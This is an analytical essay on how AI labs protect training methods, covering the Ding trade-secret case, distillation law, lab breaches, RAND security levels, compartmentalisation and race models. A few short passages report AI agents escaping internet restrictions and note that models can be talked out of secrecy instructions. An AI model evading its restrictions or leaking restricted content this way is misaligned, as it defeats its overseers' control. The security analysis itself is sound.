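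Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, took the bulky kind of secret. His files described the supercomputers that Google uses to train AI models, including its own TPU chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Reports of the amount vary because the case grew. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 confidential files and a later one more than 1,000, and prosecutors presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

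Ding uploaded the files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to the original indictment, he first copied the text into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. A few months after he began, a young Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated, which said that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China, an intern used his badge so he would appear to be in the office.

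Google kept good logs but took a long time to notice the pattern in Ding's uploads. According to the indictment, it questioned him in December 2023 about some newer uploads, and he said he had wanted a record of his work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from the previous year.

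In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those convictions on 20 August for lack of such evidence. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

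Prosecutors had to show that Ding copied the files and what he planned to do with them, but not that anyone had built a computer from them. If he had only read the documents at work and remembered five design principles, Google would have had no uploads to find, and a jury would have had to separate those principles from what an experienced engineer knows anyway.

### Is distillation theft?

A lab can usually claim breach of contract when a competitor copies its outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, so a customer who agrees to them and then distils a competing model breaches the contract. It is much less clear that the customer has also misappropriated a trade secret. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on the question (*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, 2026).

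The case against calling it theft to pay for API access and study a model's replies is that this resembles reverse engineering, which the DTSA allows. A company may buy a competitor's product, study it and build its own version. Tishler also gives the opposing argument. A buyer who takes a machine apart is examining something the seller handed over, but a lab allows only controlled access to its model, partly to protect abilities that cost it billions of dollars.

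Tishler's most useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 decision about insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public website. The appeals court held that each quote was public, but that taking so many by machine could still be an improper way to acquire the secret database behind them. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

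The comparison has a weakness. Compulife's secret was its database, and enough quotes reproduced part of it. Claude's replies reproduce only its behaviour, which Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that Claude's abilities are themselves the secret.

Some kinds of distillation would be easier to attack. The DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes would count against the companies that used them. The hidden chain of thought is also a better candidate for a trade secret than the final answer, because labs deliberately withhold it. Someone who tricks a model into revealing that text looks less like a customer studying a product. A breach of the terms of service is weaker evidence of impropriety, because a customer who agrees not to build a competing model hasn't thereby agreed to keep anything secret.

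Proof would be difficult even if a court accepted the theory. A developer could say that it had used the other model's answers only to check its own model, and Tishler points out that checking and training can produce very similar traffic. Elon Musk admitted at the trial of his suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A start-up that builds on a model with freely downloadable weights may not know that the model's developer distilled it from Claude, and the DTSA covers only people who knew or had reason to know.

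A contract claim avoids most of these questions, but it works only against the party that accepted the terms, which may be a reseller, and the lab has to prove its losses. Copyright is little help, since OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in the output.

The American government can also punish foreign companies without a lawsuit. A law that took effect in January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who engage in significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October 2026. Those sanctions concerned copied files. To use the 2023 law against distillation, the government would first have to treat distillation as trade-secret theft, and no court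 has settled whether it is.

### When the method is already out

A court that finds misappropriation can order the defendant to stop using the secret and pay damages. Under the DTSA, damages can cover the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, or the court can award a reasonable royalty instead. Suppose a lab spent $100 million training a model with a stolen method and would have spent $200 million without it. A court could award the $100 million saved, and up to $200 million more if the theft was wilful and malicious. The suing lab would also have to show that the method, rather than better data or luck, produced the saving.

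Independent discovery limits both remedies. If the defendant would have found the method within six months anyway, the theft gave it a head start of only six months, and a court may base its order on that period. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on using secrets about a tape recorder for two years, roughly the time honest competitors would have needed to develop a similar machine. In AI, where rivals typically match a new capability in six to eight months, a ban calculated this way might be shorter than the lawsuit. Apple will have waited just over a year for its trial, but it got OpenAI's promise after about three months. For a training method, early orders of this sort may therefore matter more than the final judgment.

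Such an order also works better on files than on knowledge. A judge can have laptops searched and code deleted, and could perhaps make a lab withdraw a model trained with a stolen method. But the lab's researchers would still know that the method works. They could look for a different way to get the same result, and it would be hard to tell whether the stolen idea had guided them.

American courts also have little power over a company whose staff, chips and money are all in China. If a thief publishes the method, it soon stops being a secret. The lab can still claim damages from the thief, but any other developer who reads about it in good faith may use it.

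## What would it take to protect training methods?

By the time a lab goes to court, it has already lost control of its method, so labs have to rely mainly on their own security. The public record suggests that outsiders can get at a lab's internal discussions more easily than at its models.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole information from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, and didn't notify the police because its executives believed the hacker had no ties to a government, according to Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024). According to a Reuters investigation in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. But colleagues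 discussing a project can easily mention details that OpenAI left out of its public report on GPT-4.

Two more break-ins became public in 2026, both by attackers testing the lab's defences. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic's systems. Cathedral's human researchers had tried for days without success, but its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents read meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity and that it cut off Cathedral's access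 the same day.

Also in October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the device behind a television about two days after he allegedly installed it. Meetings in that room often covered research and product plans, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox. Prosecutors have yet to prove these claims at trial.

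Labs also lose material by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed on the internet without a password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly included the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public software update. Developers had copied roughly half a million lines before the company could withdraw them. The code showed how Anthropic connects its model to tools and manages long tasks, but not how it trains the model.

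Some employees share secrets with people they consider allies. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, which they had reportedly given to an outside AI safety organisation, according to ACS's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*.

These cases can't show how often methods leak, because successful spies, unlike security companies, don't publicise their break-ins. They do show what labs check first. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached neither source code nor weights. Neither statement rules out that someone read or heard about a training method. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report, a former OpenAI researcher said that conversations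 like those in Anthropic's Slack messages can reveal how a company trains its models even if the hackers never get the weights.

### What have labs promised to protect?

Labs' public security commitments are mostly about model weights. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. They made the same promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

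The companies' own safety frameworks also emphasize protecting weights. Google DeepMind's framework defines levels of security against the theft of weights. In 2024 the company placed itself at level 0, the lowest, as Aschenbrenner pointed out in Situational Awareness. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, is meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for strong security around its most capable models but doesn't define a separate level of protection for methods.

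Measures that protect weights may do little to protect methods. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. Stealing a terabyte of weights would therefore take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice the traffic. But the Chinchilla rule would fit in a 100-byte message, and no practical speed limit would stop that.

The frameworks' emphasis on weights is reasonable because their main concern is catastrophic misuse, and a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. Stealing a method mostly hurts the lab's business, so labs have commercial reasons to protect their methods. But they haven't promised outsiders any particular level of protection.

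Most of what is known about how frontier labs protect their methods in practice comes from press reports. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict information to small groups. While it was developing o1, for example, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection.

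Five people familiar with OpenAI described looser habits to Reuters, as NDTV reports. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. It also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. According to one source, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

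In November OpenAI announced another round of internal security work, this time with Cathedral's help. It also increased its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, with payments of up to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). These steps should make break-ins harder, but they do less to prevent leaks by employees who already know the methods.

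### Forty-four ways to lose a method

In May 2025, RAND held a workshop on the security of algorithmic insights. Ten experts attended in San Francisco and ten more contributed remotely. With their help, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running malicious code, stealing logins, breaking access-control systems, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, human sources, surveillance of data and networks, physical access to equipment, and attacks through suppliers.

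Thirty-eight of the routes come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The six new ones matter mainly because people can put a method into words or show it on a screen:

- An outsider draws information out of an employee in conversation.
- A former employee reveals it.
- Someone watches or listens from outside the building.
- Someone watches or listens from inside it.
- A stranger reads a screen over an employee's shoulder.
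- An attacker tampers with training data so that a model later gives insights away.

The experts worried most about human sources. Software can do little to stop an employee from talking too freely. They also thought even amateurs could use some routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The known incidents fit that judgement fairly well, since Anthropic published Claude Code's source itself and Cathedral got in through ordinary business software.

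### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. Each level is designed to stop a stronger attacker than the one before and includes the measures of all the levels below it. The table shows the budget an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, encryption, software that detects intruders | Very low |
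| 2 | A skilled hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Access according to job, secure messaging, staff training, exit procedures | Low, though teams see less of each other's work |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable, with slower sharing and less choice of tools |
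| 4 | A leading state agency using 100 specialists for a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded and soundproof rooms, remote work only from approved places, travel rules | High, with limits on employees' private lives |
| 5 | A top state agency using 1,000 specialists for years and up to $1 billion | Separate secure sites, security-cleared staff, no remote work, separate suppliers | Severe, because security takes priority even when systems fail |

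Most of the measures in the first two levels are good practice for any technology company. Level 2 includes whistleblower protection, which may give employees with safety concerns less reason to take confidential material to outsiders. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do.

Working at a lab at level 4 would be very different from working at a software company. Employees might have to report personal relationships and get approval for social media posts. They might also have to take holidays, so that others can notice anything odd in their work while they are away. The lab might also plant false information in documents to trace leaks, but a researcher could mistake a false setting for a real one and waste a training run on it.

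At level 5, a lab might require staff to live on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The lab would probably need government help to vet staff and build the facilities.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level, because the right one depends on the insight and on who is likely to want it. They also don't measure how much each level slows research, so the entries in the cost column are informed judgements. Only one of the 20 experts had AI research listed as a specialty, so the panel knew more about attacks than about how restrictions hinder daily work.

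The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the importance of compartments and personnel security, but they disagreed about physical security. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against foreign states. Alfozan's alleged recorder is a reason to take the risk to conversations seriously. Soundproof walls wouldn't have stopped a device inside the room, but tighter control over who could enter might have.

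The experts also argued about productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threats were real and that strong security would disrupt work, but they differed over whether a lab's methods are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Secure buildings and vetting systems can take years to set up, while rivals usually match a new capability within six to eight months. A level 5 site started today would therefore be ready too late to protect today's methods. Building one makes sense only if the lab expects to keep producing valuable secrets for years.

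### How Dr Chen gets an answer

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person can access only the part they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary lab whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of training text.

In a lab with no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves a copy on her laptop. At level 1, outsiders have more trouble getting in, but any employee can still open the recipe.

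Compartments begin at level 2 as an informal habit. The training team keeps its files to itself, so Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how the recipe depends on the data, without the recipe itself. Someone who breaks into her account now finds only the summary. But the arrangement works only as long as managers stick to it.

At level 3 the lab gives each compartment a codename, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The lab's computers enforce the list. A member of the training team writes a summary for Dr Chen and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. If one person keeps requesting material from many compartments, the monitoring software should raise an alarm.

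At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all the data team's computers still can't read the training team's files. Two authorised people must approve the summary. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient, and her computer tracks any document she derives from it.

At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question to administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two researchers write an answer inside a secure site, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to a handover point on a controlled storage device. People who work in one of the most sensitive compartments can't have access to another, and they may have to wait through a cooling-off period before transferring between them.

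In the scenario, Dr Chen asks only one question, but research usually involves a series of questions, each prompted by the last answer. If she needs ten rounds and each takes a week at level 5, her team would wait ten weeks to settle what it could have settled in an afternoon's conversation. By then the lab might have lost much of its lead. She may also not know what to ask. If the training team has already tried a data mixture that failed, she could repeat the experiment because nobody thought to mention it.

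### How long would a secret last?

The benefit of compartments depends on how soon rivals would find the method anyway. The following model is illustrative, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose n people know a secret, each leaks it at a yearly rate h, and rivals rediscover it at a yearly rate λ. The chance that it is still secret after t years is

e^−(nh + λ)t

The half-life, which is the time it takes for that chance to fall to 50%, is

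half-life = ln 2 / (nh + λ)

If h is 1%, each person has about a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year. A Google DeepMind employee has roughly a 7% chance of joining one of three main rivals within a year, so this would mean that about one in seven of those who moved gave the secret away. If λ is 1, rivals need a year on average to find the method themselves.

If 200 people know the secret, nh is 2 and the half-life is 0.693 / 3 years, or 2.8 months. If the lab cuts the number to 20, nh falls to 0.2 and the half-life rises to 6.9 months, a gain of about four months. If rivals would never find the method on their own, the same cut would raise the half-life from 4.2 months to 3.5 years.

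| People who know | Rivals never find it (λ = 0) | Rivals need four years on average (λ = 0.25) | Rivals need one year on average (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 months | 3.7 months | 2.8 months |
| 20 | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 6.9 months |
| 5 | 13.9 years | 2.3 years | 7.9 months |
| Nobody leaks | No limit | 2.8 years | 8.3 months |

If rivals would take a year on average to find a method themselves, even perfect security gives the secret a half-life of only 8.3 months. Cutting the number of people who know the method from 200 to 20 achieves most of the possible gain, and cutting it further to five adds only a month. Extreme measures make sense only for methods that rivals would struggle to find. A lab may not know which of its methods those are, because it can't see how close its rivals are to finding them.

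The model assumes that people leak independently and that the rates stay constant, but neither assumption is quite true. If three colleagues leave together and all reveal the same method, the model counts three separate chances of a leak when there was only one, so it underestimates how long the secret will last. Break-ins cause the opposite error, because they can expose a secret however few people know it. If hackers reach the relevant files once every two years on average, that adds 0.5 to the leak rate. With 20 people and no rediscovery, the half-life then drops from 3.5 years to one year. The rediscovery rate can also jump, as it probably did when OpenAI announced o1.

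OpenAI's ten months of secrecy before that announcement are consistent with the model but don't test it. If λ is 1, a secret would have a 29% chance of lasting ten months with 50 people in the know, and an 8% chance with 200. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people had the details. Part of the secret also got out months before the launch, when journalists wrote about the project under the names Q* and Strawberry, though apparently not in enough detail for anyone to copy it.

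In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. He thought thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024. If he is right, labs could greatly reduce n with security far short of level 5.

He cites quantitative trading firms as a success. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms stay profitable. But trading firms often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months, which Californian labs can't require. Even trading firms don't always keep their secrets. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, over a strategy it valued highly, and they later settled.

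Aschenbrenner also argues that security is worth having even if it slows research by 10%, because keeping 90% of the progress is better for the country than having all of it stolen. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab that works 10% more slowly improves about fivefold, so it loses a factor of 1.2 in compute efficiency each year. That loss is small if everything would otherwise leak immediately. Security is less worthwhile if rivals do most of their own research, because the lab then falls further behind them every year while its secrets last only a few months longer.

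### What compartments did for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to compartmentalise research on a large scale. Its secrecy began with physicists. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and most resisted at first. In autumn 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could be used in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging he didn't publish them. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much Bothe's result influenced that choice.

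General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project in 1942, wanted people to know only what their jobs required. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and most had no idea they were helping to build a bomb. Restricting information this way kept a lot secret. Germany and Japan apparently never learned how the bomb worked, and Vice-President Harry Truman received a full account only after he became president.

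They also caused problems. At Oak Ridge, the site that produced enriched uranium, workers didn't know that too much of it in one place, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and the army had to let scientists explain it to the plant's staff. Richard Feynman, who supervised some of the calculations at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled that his technicians finished three problems in nine months when they didn't know what the work was for. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. They also found better ways to organise the work, so knowing its purpose wasn't the only reason they sped up.

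Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let its scientists talk to one another fairly freely, because they had to combine the parts into a working weapon. Klaus Fuchs, one of those scientists, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist there, separately gave it information too. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American design. Espionage is usually estimated to have saved it one or two years.

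Compartments therefore worked well against people who knew only one part, but failed where someone had to know how the parts fitted together. AI labs have the same difficulty, because the people who plan a large training run need to know about the architecture, the data and the reinforcement learning. They are also the people a spy would most like to recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that their rule against sharing staff between top compartments is particularly hard to apply in AI research for this reason.

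Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

The Manhattan Project had advantages that a company lacks. It could rely on military law, and its staff expected restrictions to end with the war. A rival that knew the design also needed enormous plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, so a leak didn't lead to a bomb for years. But a large AI developer that learns a new training method may already have the chips to use it.

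### AI assistants that can read everything

Labs increasingly give staff AI assistants that search internal documents, code and messages. These assistants can accidentally reveal one team's restricted information to another. Suppose the assistant has its own account with access to every team's files. An employee who can't open the training team's folder asks why the latest run was so cheap, and the assistant reads the folder and summarises it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this among the emerging risks that worry security staff at frontier labs.

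The basic remedy is to have the search software check the employee's permissions before it passes any text to the model. Telling the model to keep secrets is weaker protection, because people can often talk a model into ignoring such instructions. A permission check doesn't help if the lab has trained the assistant on confidential code, because the information is then in the assistant's weights, where folder permissions don't apply. Level 2 therefore includes controls on using sensitive insights as training data.

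An AI assistant makes an insider more effective even if it enforces every access permission. According to NDTV, prosecutors say Alfozan used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. Someone could search for training methods in the same way. An employee could also ask the assistant what a hundred documents they are allowed to read imply together, even if each one reveals little.

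AI also weakens the protection that codebases used to get from their size and complexity. OpenAI's main repository was so dense that it may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much code. If an assistant can reduce a training pipeline to the ten design choices that matter, an employee can memorize them and leave without copying a file.

Agents that do research pose a further problem because they need to know the methods. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, according to ACS. The published accounts concern what the agents did to other organisations' systems. But an agent with internal code in its working memory could also leak some of it, for instance by pasting it into a public website while looking for help with a bug.

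At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. A frontier lab could comply more easily than most companies because it can run its own model on its own computers. The lab would still have to decide which compartments that model may read. A separate assistant for each compartment would be safer, but then Dr Chen's assistant couldn't tell her that a team in another compartment had already tried her idea.

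Assistants also help defenders, because a question to an assistant, unlike one to a colleague over lunch, leaves a record of its exact wording, who asked it and when. According to Engadget, investigators in the Alfozan case found that a chatbot account tied to his spouse contained prompts about how to build a continuous audio recorder. OpenAI says it used its own models to examine the recorder and work out who had planted it.

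## How does competition shape what labs publish and hide?

Even a lab that could keep every method secret would probably choose to publish some of them, because papers help it hire and published tools can become standard. But a lab that sells access to the best model may lose customers by explaining how it built it, while a lab that is behind has much less to lose.

### What a lab gets for publishing

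Researchers value publication partly because papers show future employers what they can do. In a 2004 study of biologists who had received several job offers, the economist Scott Stern found that firms that let their scientists publish paid roughly a quarter less. If the same held for junior AI researchers on $350,000 a year, a lab with a thousand of them could save up to $88 million a year by letting them publish. Biologists may be a poor guide to AI researchers, but $88 million is small for a company that spends billions on chips, and the company could lose more than that in sales if a rival copied one of its methods.

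Publishing can also set a standard. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to other software, and OpenAI adopted it four months later. Anthropic gained more software that works with Claude, and it did not have to reveal how it trains Claude.

Credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first. A lab that expects a competitor to publish the same method next month has little reason to stay silent, because it would soon lose both the secret and the credit.

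### Why followers give more away

Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year by selling access to its model, and a follower with a slightly worse model earns $100 million. If the follower releases its weights, other companies can run the model and undercut both of them. The follower risks at most $100 million a year, while the leader loses $500 million a year if 5% of its business moves to the free model. In return, the follower gets users, job applicants and improvements made by outsiders.

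DeepSeek's public explanations fit this reasoning. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that closed development gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing earns respect, which attracts talented people. In February 2025 the company announced that it would publish five sets of code, "sharing our small but sincere progress with full transparency".

Competition from DeepSeek also affected OpenAI. Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights.

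Meta has become more cautious about releasing its models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg defended the release of Llama's weights by pointing out that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025, while he was spending billions on a new AI unit, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason, and he may have meant it, but a company also has a commercial reason to withhold a more valuable model.

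Anthropic, one of the leading labs, said in July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison. In the same statement, it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. That policy would not hurt Anthropic but would deprive several open-weight developers of useful training data.

### What leaks do to investment

A secret that won't last is worth less, so a lab has less reason to pay for the research behind it. Suppose a private method earns a lab an extra $10 million for each month that rivals lack it, rivals need a year on average to find it themselves, and the leak rate is the same as in the earlier example. If 200 people know the method, it stays secret for four months on average and earns $40 million. If only 20 know it, it stays secret for ten months on average and earns $100 million. A $60 million research project would pay for itself only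 in the second case.

Chips hold their value better than methods do when secrets leak, because the lab with the most chips can still train the biggest model with a method every lab knows. Leaks therefore push labs to spend on compute, exclusive data and products that customers find hard to leave. They also push labs to launch quickly and earn what they can before rivals catch up, although selling a product lets distillers collect its answers and train their own models on them.

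A lead in compute can fade too. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. As all models approach 100% on tasks of that length, this engineer has less reason to pay for the most expensive one. The other wants the model to do the longest possible task without help, and task length has no obvious limit. For measures without a ceiling, the performance gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is very slow growth, since increasing compute tenfold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP raises its double logarithm (base 10) only from 1.415 to 1.431. Spending on compute is therefore more likely to give a lab a durable lead with the second kind of customer.

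Firms still have reason to do their own research when discoveries leak. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly so they can understand and use what others discover. For example, the team that got only 30% from DeepSeek's published method reached 50% after running its own experiments.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Labs that compete on speed may also take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple mathematical model. Its assumptions are:

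- Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
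- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others will do. In one example, two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ / (*e* × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. Here that gives 2 / 2 = 1, so both teams are completely safe.

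If each team knows only its own capability, a two-team race gives *s* = *c* / (*e* + 1). The stronger team chooses *s* = 0.75 and the weaker one chooses *s* = 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to choose a safety level low enough to make its rival give up. Call the leader's advantage Δ. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It gives up if

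*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With an advantage of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the danger. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.3, a leader who knew this could have been completely safe and still won, while one who knew only its own capability would have accepted a 25% risk. The table's figures are averages over all possible capabilities, calculated with the formulas in "Racing to the Precipice".

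| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42%. In the second, where the teams are less hostile but skill matters less, publishing them lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. In the third, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues found that it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

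The knowledge here is how capable the rivals are, which a benchmark score might show, not how they train their models. A leaked method has a different effect because it brings the follower closer to the leader. If both capabilities are public and *e* is 1, a leak that cuts the leader's advantage from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 70%. This is a mathematical version of the argument that guarding methods makes AI safer.

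### When secrecy is the danger

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. The chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂))

where *k* is a team's score (here e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718) and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. If *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. In less decisive races, cutting corners gains a team too little to be worth the risk.

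So far, small leads in AI have mattered little. Several labs sell good models at once, and rivals usually match a new capability within six to eight months. Openness about capabilities therefore seems more likely to reduce risk than the 2013 model suggests. This may change if the first lab to automate its research can pull far ahead of the others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how secrecy can start a race by hiding a rival's weakness. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds within two years. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned the Soviet Union had four. But openness can start a race too, as when the public launch of Sputnik pushed the American government to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu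 and colleagues chose them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested behaviour and linked falling behind to less safe choices. This supports the idea that a team that knows it is losing will take more risks. But the result came from unplanned analyses, and the risks in the game fell on individual players, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

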